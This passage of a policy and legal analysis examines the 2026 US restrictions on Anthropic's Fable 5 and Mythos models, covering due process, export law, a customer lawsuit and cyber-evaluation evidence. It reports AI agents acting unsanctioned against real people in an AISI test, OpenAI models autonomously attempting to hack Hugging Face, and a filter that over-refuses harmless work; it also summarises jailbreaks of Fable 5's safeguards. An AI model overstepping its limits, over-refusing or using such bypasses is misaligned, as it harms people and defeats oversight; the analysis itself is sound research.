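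A commentary in War on the Rocks points out that Congress has to create both a body that can evaluate models and a power to act on its findings. Without that power, officials turn to emergency tools unsuited to the problem. Orders issued under it rest on little evidence if there is no credible evaluator.

However, a statute would not make the agency fast. Mark and Scher describe the ordinary process for an important regulation. The White House can take up to 90 days to review the draft, the public gets 30 to 60 days or more to comment, and a second White House review can take another 90 days. Together, these steps can take roughly seven to eight months, not counting the time needed to write the rule and answer the comments. A developer may launch several models in that time. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt AI rules from most of this process, which would speed up rulemaking but remove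 a chance for outsiders to point out that a test is badly designed.

### What notice and hearing a developer could claim

The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government from taking someone's liberty or property without due process. This usually means notice, a chance to respond, and an impartial decision-maker. Courts decide how much process is due by weighing what the person stands to lose, how likely the procedure is to produce a mistake, and how badly extra steps would hamper the government.

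A developer's claim gets stronger after it launches a model. Mark and Scher explain that the developer must first have a legitimate entitlement, not just a hope. A company still training a model has spent a lot of money but may have no recognised right to sell access to it. Once it has paying customers, it has contracts and revenue to lose. If it also holds a licence, an agency will usually have to give it a hearing before taking the licence away, as the Supreme Court held for Georgia drivers in 1971.

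In an emergency, officials may act before holding a hearing. The Supreme Court allowed Chicago to seize spoiled food this way in 1908, and a model that helps people hack into hospitals seems at least as urgent. Officials who believed the alarming reports about Fable 5 on 12 June could probably have ordered it offline that evening without violating due process. They would have found it much harder to justify keeping it offline for the next two weeks without a hearing.

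In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the federal appeals court in Washington reviewed a presidential order forcing a Chinese-owned company to sell its wind farms near a naval training site. The court held that the government should have shown the company the unclassified evidence and given it a chance to respond. By that standard, Anthropic could have claimed a right to a written account of any unclassified part of the case against Fable 5. This presumably included much of what Amazon had found, since Amazon is a private company.

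In the dispute over the Pentagon's supply-chain label, the US District Court for the Northern District of California found that officials had shown no urgency that would excuse them from hearing Anthropic before applying the label. The Pentagon had given the company a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and the two sides had been negotiating for months. The June order followed a new report about a three-day-old model, so the government would have had a better excuse for acting quickly.

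### When a request becomes a threat

The arguments so far concern orders. Officials who only ask a developer to wait have made no formal decision, and they are free to persuade. But they may not threaten a company into suppressing speech that the government could not lawfully suppress itself.

The Supreme Court set out this rule in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of paperbacks it considered unsuitable for the young. It had no power to ban anything, but it reminded distributors that it could recommend prosecutions, and police officers visited to ask what they had done about the lists. A distributor stopped selling the books. The Court held the system unconstitutional even though the commission claimed it was only giving advice.

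The Supreme Court updated the rule in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). The National Rifle Association alleged that New York's financial regulator pressed insurers to stop doing business with it and hinted that she would overlook unrelated violations if they did. The Court unanimously let the claim proceed, asking whether a reasonable person would understand the official's conduct, in context, as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. Courts can consider the official's tone, her power over the company, whether the company felt threatened, and whether she mentioned consequences.

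If an official tells a developer that government testers have found a serious weakness and would like two more weeks to examine it, that by itself is persuasion. It looks much more like a threat if the official adds that the developer should remember what happened to Anthropic. The request to OpenAI over GPT-5.6 is harder to judge. OpenAI has a strong argument about power and context, because the request came so soon after the June order and Lutnick was involved. But OpenAI has not said publicly that anyone mentioned consequences. A developer that received a similar request after July could also cite Kessler's warning about the tools BIS has.

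Even a clear threat might not be enough for the developer to win under *Vullo*, since the rule protects speech. If a court decided that access to a model was a commercial service rather than speech, the developer would have to argue that officials had no power to carry out the threat, and a court may be reluctant to hear that argument before officials try to do so.

Customers who lose access because of a government request also have the problem of proving that the request caused the loss. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social media users complained that federal officials had pushed platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. The Supreme Court ruled six to three that the plaintiffs had no standing to sue. The platforms had their own reasons for removing posts and had begun doing so before many of the contacts with officials. The plaintiffs therefore could not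 trace their losses to particular government messages or show that the pressure was likely to harm them again.

A security firm that OpenAI left out of the GPT-5.6 preview could cite Altman's post about the launch he had planned, which is better evidence than those users had. Government lawyers would answer that OpenAI had given its own reasons for a phased launch. Once the model went on general sale, the firm would also have had to show that it was likely to be left out in the same way again.

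A developer that is punished for refusing a request may instead have a retaliation claim, which has the great advantage of not requiring it to prove that its model is speech. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, such as criticising the Pentagon, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for that response. The government then had to prove that it would have responded the same way without the speech, not just that it could have.

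The claim would be harder to win against the June order. Anthropic could cite a post, quoted by Rozenshtein, in which Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out. But Hegseth did not sign the order, and the government could cite Amazon's report and the limits it requested from OpenAI soon after the order.

### What export law leaves a court to decide

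Companies usually challenge federal agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which lets a court set aside a decision that is arbitrary, goes beyond the agency's legal authority, or was made without following a required procedure. Anthropic won much of its California case on these grounds.

ECRA exempts officials' actions under it from the APA's main provisions on rulemaking and judicial review. A developer that receives an export-control letter therefore cannot use the APA to argue that the decision was unreasonable or that BIS should have consulted the public. It can still argue only that the government violated the Constitution or that officials acted *ultra vires*, or beyond their powers. An *ultra vires* claim is much harder to win than the name suggests.

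In *Federal Express v. U.S. Department of Commerce* (2020), FedEx objected that Commerce held it liable for illegal exports inside packages even if it did not know what they contained. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled against FedEx, which lost again on appeal in 2022. A company that claims an agency exceeded its powers generally has to show that the agency did so plainly and broke a clear and mandatory command in the statute. In a 2025 case about nuclear waste, the Supreme Court compared such a claim to a Hail Mary pass, a desperate long throw in American football.

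This reduces the benefit of *Loper Bright*, which rests on the APA's requirement that judges decide questions of law for themselves. In an *ultra vires* case, a judge who thinks BIS has misread the word "export" may still have to uphold the letter if the mistake is not obvious. A developer would do better to rely on definite commands, such as ECRA's required process for interim controls or its protection for informational materials, because a judge could more easily find a clear breach of either one.

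A developer could also ignore the letter and defend itself if the government prosecuted. The judge would then have to decide whether serving foreign customers was a crime, and courts read unclear criminal laws in the defendant's favour. This would be a good way to get an answer, but a terrible business decision, because executives would risk prison if the court rejected their reading of the law.

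### The Legion lawsuit

The only known lawsuit against the June order came from a customer. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June. It had built its product around Anthropic's models, and some of its developers were Canadians working from Canada, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

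Legion was an unusually good plaintiff because the order itself covered its Canadian developers. If all of its staff had been Americans in the United States, the government could have blamed Legion's loss of access on Anthropic's decision to switch the model off for everyone.

MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argued that the order exceeded what ECRA, IEEPA and the APA allow. Legion also disputed that using a hosted model counts as a "release" of technology, and it relied on the protection for informational materials. The APA claim was probably the weakest because ECRA contains an exemption from the APA.

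The company asked the judge to set the order aside and planned to seek a preliminary injunction, which would have suspended the order during the case. To get one, it needed to show harm that money could not repair later. It called the damage "immediate, irreparable, and existential", arguing that a small AI company cannot catch up after falling behind competitors that keep working. That was somewhat overstated, since Anthropic's older models and other developers' models were still running. In Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*, Legion's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, gave a broader reason for suing: the government could do the same to OpenAI.

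Anthropic did not join the case. When asked about it, a spokesperson said the company was "grateful to the administration" for working to resolve the matter quickly.

*Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 7 July 2026) reports that Legion voluntarily dropped its claims after Lutnick withdrew the controls. In *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (Spencer Fane, 2026), one of Legion's lawyers said the case had been about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process", a question no judge had answered.

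Legion might have been able to continue its lawsuit. Federal courts decide only live disputes, and a case becomes moot when the judge has nothing left to order. But a defendant that stops the disputed conduct after being sued cannot always avoid a ruling. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the government had taken a man off the No Fly List and said it would not put him back based on the information it then had. The Supreme Court let his lawsuit continue because the government had not shown that it would not do the same thing again.

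Lutnick had expressly reserved the right to bring the licence requirement back, so Legion could have made a similar argument. The State Department had a stronger defence in the gun-file litigation. Pitman dismissed the claims against the department in 2023 because it had given up control of the files through a formal regulation, published ten months before the plaintiffs added the department to that lawsuit. Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement by letter, a week after Legion sued, and gave up no power permanently. Still, Legion was a small company whose software was working again, so it had little reason to pay lawyers to argue about a possible future order.

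### Why developers settle, and what would force a ruling

Anthropic could have brought a similar case with far more money behind it. It had sued the Pentagon in March and won a preliminary order after 17 days, which is quick for a federal court. The June controls lasted 18 days, so even if a judge had moved equally fast, Anthropic would have got Fable 5 back at about the same time. It would also have spent those weeks fighting the officials whose approval it wanted.

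A developer also has to think about its next model. Even if it wins in court on the meaning of "export", officials can test its products slowly, buy from someone else, or ask Congress for a stronger law. If it loses, the court will have confirmed a power over launches that every administration can use. Large developers may also have a less sympathetic reason to negotiate. Just Security suggests that as long as they have good access to the White House, they may gain more from shaping its decisions than from clear rules that would apply equally to their smaller competitors.

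The government has reasons to settle too. Rozenshtein noted three days after the June order that a long ban could shake confidence in the American AI industry. By withdrawing the order, Lutnick also avoided the risk that a judge would reject his legal theory. He could then use the theory again or count on other developers to remember it.

A court is more likely to rule on a block that lasts for months and affects someone who does not need the government's goodwill. A customer like Legion could sue, as could a foreign-owned American company that officials left off a list of approved users. In either case, the judge would probably rule on export law and might avoid the constitutional questions.

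The free-speech question would be much harder to avoid if BIS sent a university or non-profit laboratory a letter telling it not to publish a model's weights. The laboratory could explain exactly what it wanted to communicate and to whom, as the Third Circuit requires, and it could sue before publishing. The government's argument about irreparable harm would also be at its strongest, because it could not recall the weights once they were published. Officials could still end the case by withdrawing the letter, but then the laboratory would be free to publish.

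## How dangerous were the restricted models, and who should judge?

A court reviewing a block would eventually have to ask how dangerous the model was. A good deal of public testing leaves little doubt that Mythos was much better than earlier models at turning software flaws into working attacks. There is less evidence about Fable 5, the public version with safeguards, and very little about the weakness that led to the June order.

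### What the tests of Mythos measured

In April, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It reports that the model solved 73% of AISI's expert-level exercises, which require breaking into a target and retrieving a hidden piece of text. Before April 2025, no model could solve any exercise at that level.

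Those exercises test one skill at a time, whereas a real attack links many. AISI therefore built a simulated attack on a company network with 32 steps, which it estimates would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it. It did so in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in six of ten attempts. But OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which anyone could buy, finished in three of ten, the same as the first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested.

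The simulation was easier than a real attack. AISI started the model inside the network and told it what to achieve. Nobody was defending the network, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had got in, but could not say whether it would succeed against good defences. AISI later built a similar network with antivirus software on every machine and a few other basic protections, though still with nobody responding to alarms. The protections helped, but only near the end of the attack. By June no model had finished it, although the best had reached step 21 of 23, according to results AISI supplied for Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

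Anthropic's own claims were stronger. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe giving two models flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine and asking for working exploits. Opus 4.6 produced two in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. Anthropic engineers with no security training also asked the model to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete exploit by morning. If that is typical, the model makes the most difference to people who could not have carried out such an attack before.

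Outsiders could not check most of this in April, because more than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched and Anthropic could not responsibly describe them. The company published cryptographic fingerprints of some of its findings so it could later prove that it had them at the time. It also hired security contractors to review 198 of the model's reports, and they gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases.

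Better evidence came in May from ExploitBench, a test by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd. It uses 41 repaired flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and leaves V8's defences switched on. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview exploited 21 of the flaws to run arbitrary code. No other model did this with the same setup, though one did so twice with its developer's private tools. Anthropic ran the tests of its own models, but the researchers who built the benchmark checked the results and transcripts.

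### Finding flaws and exploiting them

The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June. Its paper, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), treated finding flaws and exploiting them as separate skills, and combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure exploitation, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics who had seen no difference between the two models had compared GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos, or had used tests on which both models were already close to the maximum score.

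The gain in finding flaws is harder to measure. Among 21 notable organisations, newly recorded serious flaws were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was also giving its partners up to $100 million in free use of its models, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited data-transfer program that its maintainers had already searched with other AI tools. Epoch AI thinks the model's practical advantage in finding flaws may be that it raises fewer false alarms overall and is better at identifying which flaws matter.

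Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5 fit this reading. The table compares the model's scores with its safeguards off to those of Opus 4.8, the strongest model Anthropic sold to the public before Fable 5.

| Test | What the score counts | Mythos 5 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Known flaws reproduced from a description | 83.8% | 83.1% | 78.1% |
| OSS-Fuzz | Programs crashed with no hint about the flaw | 80.0% | 76.7% | 61.5% |
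| ExploitBench | Stages of an attack on V8 reached | 78% | 69% | 40% |
| Firefox 147 | Attempts that ended in a working exploit | 88.4% | 70.8% | 8.8% |

Mythos 5 is only slightly better than Opus 4.8 at reproducing a known flaw, but about ten times as likely to produce a working Firefox exploit. The Firefox test leaves out some of the browser's defences, so the figure overstates what an attacker could do to a real user. The OSS-Fuzz results suggest that Mythos 5 is also somewhat better at finding flaws, though they depend partly on skill in exploiting them.

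Anthropic nevertheless put Mythos 5 in the lower of its two cyber risk tiers, for models that still need human help with large operations. The upper tier is for models that can run whole operations alone and invent new methods of attack. So Sacks's term "cyberweapon" goes further than Anthropic's formal assessment, although the company's public warnings did a lot to encourage such language.

### What the April leak says about wider access

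The tests measure what someone could do with Mythos, but the April objection was also about who might gain access to it. Some outsiders already had access by then. On 7 April, the day Anthropic announced the model, a few members of a private Discord group that looks for unreleased models gained access to it. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group used information that hackers had taken from another company, Mercor, to guess where the model was, according to Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg. The group had been using Mythos regularly, though reportedly not for hacking, and still had access when Bloomberg published its story two weeks later. Anthropic said it was investigating access through a supplier's systems and had no evidence that its own systems were affected.

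At that point, Tech Brew (2026) counted only about 40 organisations with permission to use the model. The leak shows that a short list of partners does not guarantee secrecy, but it is weak evidence that a longer list would have been worse. The group got in through a supplier, not a partner, so Anthropic could have halved its list of partners without closing that route.

More partners still mean more employees and contractors who could share an account. Suppose each organisation has a 1% chance of leaking access in a year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak is then about 40% with 50 organisations and 70% with 120. Nobody knows the real rate, and careful vetting could make the new partners safer than the old ones. How quickly Anthropic notices a leak may matter more than the number of partners, because it can close a hosted account once it knows of the leak. Unauthorised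 people used its most closely guarded model for two weeks in April, which is a stronger argument for the White House's caution than the addition of 70 partners.

### How serious the June jailbreak was

According to Fortune (2026), officials maintained that the bypass of Fable 5 unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities, even after Anthropic told them that other models could do the same things. They also reasoned that if American researchers could get past the safeguards, so could foreign adversaries (CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*). That reasoning is sound, but it doesn't show what an adversary would gain, and the government has not published any test results that would.

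In a comparison published on 30 June, Anthropic reported that three other models, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws that Amazon's report described Fable 5 finding. All eight models Anthropic tried, including the small, cheap Haiku 4.5, could write the one demonstration of an exploit. If this is right, the bypass gave an attacker nothing new. Amazon worked with Anthropic on the review and has not publicly disputed the result, but no outsider has published a repeat of the test.

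Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and sits on a Commerce Department technical advisory committee, was the only outside expert known to have read the research at the time. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers used code with publicly known flaws and code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused one request but helped with another, and the researchers then needed several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that test repairs. She considers this ordinary defensive work, not a bypass.

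The second part of that claim goes too far, since the model had refused a request and the researchers got it to help anyway. A script that tests a repair may have to trigger the flaw, so it can also be useful to an attacker. But her description supports Anthropic on the main point. Success on test code with known or planted flaws cannot show that a model will find new ones in well-guarded software. Kahn (2026) also notes that the technique did not unlock Mythos's most potent skill, combining several flaws into a complete attack.

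Moussouris also wrote that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour, and that trying would only make the model worse for defenders. She was wrong that it couldn't be fixed, since Anthropic's new filter blocks the technique, according to the company's figures. But she was right about the effect on defenders, because the filter also stops more harmless work.

About 100 security professionals, including Moussouris, signed the open letter against the order. She wrote that her colleagues had not yet read the research, so their signatures are not further evidence about the bypass. The signatories argued more generally that Mythos-class models "are not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. That claim is defensible for finding flaws, but for exploiting them it is hard to reconcile with the ExploitBench results.

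The best reason to worry about Fable 5 came from a different test, which Anthropic had published in its system card on launch day. Within a few hours, AISI's testers got Fable 5 to answer single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. About two days later, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of an attack. They could not make it complete long tasks reliably, but they were working on changes that might. These were interim results, and AISI warned against using the time taken to compare Fable 5 with other models. Still, this technique seems to have been broader than Amazon's. Anthropic did not mention the technique in its statement of 12 June, where it said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak and that the possible jailbreaks disclosed to it were harmless or minor. The first claim was accurate, but the second is hard to reconcile with what AISI had told the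 company.

Other testers had much less success. In a public competition, people made about 100,000 attempts and found two narrow jailbreaks, both on simpler tasks. But they were attacking Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards, and unlike a real attacker, they could not fully automate their attempts or go back a step after the filter blocked them.

On the public evidence, Anthropic was right that Amazon's finding was minor. Officials still had reason to worry about jailbreaks in general, because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights. A jailbreak that reliably defeated the filters would give the public something close to Mythos 5.

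### Which danger to measure

Much of the June argument was between people who were measuring different things. Someone who looks only at underlying capability will see Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as equally dangerous. Capability alone is the right measure when a developer plans to publish the weights or a thief might take them, because safeguards then offer little protection. It is too strict for hosted models, because by that measure no safeguard could make a capable model acceptable.

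Anthropic prefers to measure a model's capability with its safeguards in place. Since Opus 4.8 takes over when Fable 5's filters detect cyber work, the company concludes that the two models are about equally capable on such tasks. In one set of tests, the filters caught 407 of 410 attempts to write exploits, but only after 27 turns on average, so an attacker might get some useful work out of Fable 5, the stronger model, before the switch. The measure also depends on how long the filters withstand attack. Anthropic expected them to last several days against continuous attack by leading experts, but a foreign intelligence service could keep trying for longer.

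The most useful measure for a decision about access is added risk, meaning what attackers could do after the launch that they could not already do with other models. Added risk therefore depends partly on the safeguards on older models. Anthropic built an automated attacker that tried to get models to complete short hacking tasks. It succeeded on 57% of them with Opus 4.8 and 5% with Fable 5. According to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), AISI had also found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours, and that model stayed on sale. A criminal with a task that an older model could handle would therefore have had little reason to choose Fable 5. Fable 5 would have added danger only on tasks too hard for older models, but Anthropic mostly tested its safeguards on tasks those models could usually do.

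If the legal standard is added risk and officials compare each model only with the latest one on sale, developers can make large advances in small steps, none of which looks dangerous. Mythos 5, for example, is only modestly better than Mythos Preview but far ahead of what the public could buy. A regulator could instead compare new models with those of a year earlier, or with published weights, which will stay available whatever it does. It would also need an upper limit that applies even if a competitor has already crossed it, and it would have to keep the comparison up to date. In July, AISI and its American counterpart CAISI found that the new Chinese model Kimi K3 still trailed the leading closed American models on cyber tasks, but the gap could shrink quickly.

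Anthropic has proposed a scale for rating jailbreaks by four things: how much the user gains over existing tools, how many kinds of attack the technique helps with, how much effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack, and how easily others could discover it. Amazon's finding would score very low on the first but might score fairly high on the last, because the technique was simple. Anthropic benefits from a scale that puts so much weight on what competitors' models can do, but officials would need to know the same four things. In June, the two sides had no agreed way to discuss them.

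### Who should judge

The developer knows the most about its model and can test it for months. Anthropic also published more than any other party to the dispute, including AISI's unwelcome result. But it gains from describing Mythos as extraordinary when announcing it, and from describing a jailbreak as trivial when officials want the product withdrawn. Its statement of 12 June is a good example of why a developer should supply evidence but not make the final judgment about it.

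The NSA, which makes the formal finding under the June executive order, probably knows more than any developer about what foreign hackers can already do. That knowledge is essential for judging how much risk a model adds. But the NSA also uses these models itself, and because its threshold is classified, outsiders can't tell whether it treats two companies alike. Officials cited the NSA's look at Amazon's findings to support the June order, but the public still doesn't know what the agency concluded. Its judgement may be correct, but because it was secret, it could not persuade the security experts who signed the letter, and Anthropic had nothing specific to answer.

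AISI comes closest to being a good technical judge. It reported both that Mythos was a real advance and that AISI's tests included no defenders, which gave little help to either the company or its critics. But it depends on developers for access, and it had only a short time with Fable 5. It is also part of a foreign government, which may make American officials reluctant to rely on it. CAISI could do the same job in the United States if it published its results, instead of leaving Anthropic to report CAISI's opinion. Testing also has risks. AISI disclosed that AI agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation.

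A private expert can be quicker, but someone has to choose the expert. Anthropic chose Moussouris, who then signed the letter against the order. Kahn reports that an anonymous source told Axios the administration regarded her as a "radical Democrat". Neither makes her reading of the research wrong, but it would have carried more weight if both sides had agreed beforehand on who would review the research.

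Courts are the most independent of these options and have to give reasons. They can question experts, read classified material in private, and make both sides produce evidence. But a judge can't run a hacking test, and a court would rarely finish in the few days available for the first decision. Courts are better suited to checking whether officials had real evidence and applied the same standard to everyone. Senator Mark Warner, who accepts that some restrictions may be justified, told CyberScoop that decisions need "clear rules and consistent standards". A public tester should measure the model, the NSA should add what it knows about attackers, and a court should review the result if the developer objects.

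### Results that would settle the question

The most informative test would use tasks that Mythos 5 can do and Opus 4.8 cannot, such as many of the Firefox exploits. Testers would try them on Fable 5 with Amazon's technique, and then with the best version of AISI's. If Fable 5 did no better than Opus 4.8, the launch added very little danger. If it scored close to Mythos 5, officials were right to be alarmed, even if Amazon's report was poor evidence of the danger. AISI's final results would also help, particularly if they show whether its testers ever got Fable 5 to complete a long attack.

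A second test would have people with moderate hacking skills attack a network whose defenders respond to alarms. Each would have the same budget but use a different model, either Fable 5, GPT-5.5, or the best model with published weights. This would measure how much a realistic attacker gains, and the fixed budget would remove the problem Epoch AI had with the rise in reported flaws.

The useful evidence about the April plan is in records rather than tests. Anthropic could publish how many times outsiders have got into Mythos, whether they came through partners or suppliers, and how long each intrusion lasted. If outsiders got in through the partners added in June no more often than through the first 50, the White House's worry about the number of partners was misplaced. Anthropic required customer data from Fable 5 to be kept for 30 days, so in June it could have searched for other people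 using Amazon's technique, but it has not said whether anyone else used it.

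## What blocking access achieves and what it costs

Blocking a dangerous model may not make anyone safer. A block is worthwhile only if it keeps the model from people who would misuse it or gives defenders time that they use, and if that benefit outweighs what everyone else loses. The restrictions of 2026 produced some evidence, mostly about those losses.

### What officials wanted the time for

In June an administration official told Axios that Anthropic's models had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems. According to Hindustan Times, Senator Mark Warner said on 11 June, the day before the order, that the head of the NSA, General Joshua Rudd, had told him Mythos broke into almost all of the government's classified systems within hours. Warner's account is secondhand and doesn't say how much access testers gave the model at the start. But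 if it is even roughly right, officials had a great deal to repair, which helps explain why they wanted the models locked down.

They had wanted time to make repairs before then. Under the May draft of the executive order, government testers would have used frontier models to find and patch weaknesses in federal, state and local networks and in critical infrastructure, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Postpones Signing AI Security Order Over Parts He Disliked* (2026).

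AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* calls this kind of head start "preparation time". Defenders need the model to search for new flaws, but they can repair known ones without it. When Anthropic's partners lost access to Mythos 5 in June, they had a backlog of flaws to patch. So even a pause that cut off everyone's access could have helped if maintainers had spent it working through the backlog.

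### Whether anyone used it

The best evidence that defenders use a head start comes from restrictions that developers adopted voluntarily. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, credit the limited launch of Mythos Preview with letting trusted defenders find more than 10,000 flaws before attackers had a similar model. They work for Anthropic, and the figure does not show how many of the flaws were repaired.

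OpenAI's restricted model GPT-6 Cyber is a firmer example, because Mozilla, which maintains Firefox, confirmed the benefit. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026), Mozilla rated all 81 flaws the model found as highly severe and has released fixes for many of them. Mozilla had already used several earlier frontier models to harden Firefox, so a head start with one model evidently leaves flaws that the next model can find.

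There is much less evidence about the delays the government sought. Axios reports that Altman called the government's technical capabilities "impressive", but neither side has said what OpenAI changed in GPT-5.6 during the talks. Anthropic trained a new filter for Fable 5. These repairs were to the models and did nothing to protect the networks that attackers might target.

The White House announced Gold Eagle, its programme for getting flaws patched, two weeks after Lutnick lifted the controls on Anthropic. Officials have not said which government systems they hardened in the meantime. If Rudd's account was right, 18 days was a very short time to repair almost every classified system. Officials seem more likely to have decided that the new filter was good enough, or that they could finish the repairs after Fable 5 came back.

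### Why a ban on foreigners stopped everyone

Anthropic says it switched the models off for Americans as well because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. It gives 1 July as the date when Fable 5 returned and mentions no earlier, partial return. Thubron is therefore probably mistaken in reporting, in *A legal tech startup is suing the US government*, that the company restored Fable 5 with nationality checks while the order was still in force. If the report is right, a partial ban was practical after all.

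Even passport checks would not stop a determined attacker, and they would block law-abiding foreigners more reliably than spies. Cynthia Kaiser, a former official in the FBI's cyber division, told Hindustan Times that hackers can buy American identities on the black market, along with tools for jailbreaking models. Anthropic already bars users in China, yet people there get access to Claude fairly easily.

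The law scholar Peter Swire told Scientific American that the administration's real goal was to block everyone, Americans included. If he is right, the total shutdown achieved the government's goal, and the difficulty of checking nationality helped bring it about.

The order also covered the foreign staff who might have to repair the model. Helen Toner of Georgetown University told Hindustan Times that barring them is essentially equivalent to stopping a company's AI research. That is true of a long ban, but Anthropic trained a filter that blocked Amazon's technique in 18 days, even though its foreign staff were barred from Mythos 5 for the first two weeks. The restriction may have slowed the work.

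AISI also lost access. Its testers had made the most worrying progress against Fable 5's safeguards, so the order interrupted the work of the outsiders best placed to find the next jailbreak before a criminal did.

### Kimi K3 and the models nobody can recall

A block also achieves little if attackers can get the same capability elsewhere. On 16 July, 16 days after the controls on Anthropic ended, the Chinese developer Moonshot launched Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights by 27 July. A CNBC report reposted as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) said that K3 had largely caught up with Fable and GPT-5.6. This was roughly true of general work but not of hacking.

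| Test | What the score counts | Kimi K3 | American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program Bench | Programming | 77.8 | Fable 5: 76.8; GPT-5.6 Sol: 77.6 |
| DeepSWE | Programming | 67.5 | Fable 5: 70.0; GPT-5.6 Sol: 73.0 |
| ExploitBench | Flaws exploited to run arbitrary code | 0 of 41 | Best models: 20 of 41 on average |
| The Last Ones | Average step reached in a 32-step attack | 17 | Best models: 28.5 |

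The programming scores come from Digital Trends' *New open weight AI from China is toppling the best of OpenAI*. Moonshot warned that the comparison was uneven because an older model may have answered some of the questions put to Fable 5, and safeguards may have restricted GPT-5.6 Sol. It also conceded that both rivals were better to use overall.

The hacking scores come from UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K3 finished the simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest models finished it in six or seven. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found a similar pattern on another set of long hacking tasks. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model had scored zero on these tasks. Closed models began to solve some in early 2026, and K3 later did too.

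The two institutes tested the American models with their safeguards switched off, so the gap they measured is wider than the one a criminal would find. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, whereas Fable 5 routes most such requests to a weaker model. An attacker choosing between K3 and the public version of Fable 5 might well have preferred K3.

Open-weight models have improved a good deal since then. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared the leading models on a general index on 3 December. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched the score the best closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, level with Fable 5. So Amazon, whose report set off the June order, has now published the weights of a model about as capable overall as the one the government forced offline.

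The lag is longer on hacking alone. In the summer AISI found that the best open-weight models trailed by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a more recent figure for GLM-5.3, which the Chinese developer Z.ai published in August. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* forecasts that the overall gap between Chinese and American models will grow to as much as nine months, because Chinese developers are losing access to rented chips and American ones are making their models harder to copy. Raschka's figures don't yet show this growth.

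GLM-5.3 matters most for a government deciding whether to block a model, because it can build complete attacks by itself. Fasano and colleagues found that simple tricks got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in making it look reckless to publish weights, but AISI also found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of earlier open-weight models. A letter from Lutnick could not recall GLM-5.3, because its weights are already published.

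Defenders also benefit from this permanence, because they can't suddenly lose access to a model they have downloaded and run themselves. In July, OpenAI models acting on their own tried to hack into the AI company Hugging Face. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Hugging Face used open-weight models to fend them off.

### What customers and defenders lost

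Fable 5 was offline for about 19 days, and customers got no warning. It had been on sale for only three days, so few customers can have depended on it. Legion, the customer that sued, gave no public figure for its losses, and there is no reliable estimate of customers' total losses.

Some of the disruption outlasted the shutdown, such as the new filter's interruptions to routine coding. *Fable's return and fallout* also describes users' complaints that the model now refused basic biology questions, but these complaints don't measure how often it did so.

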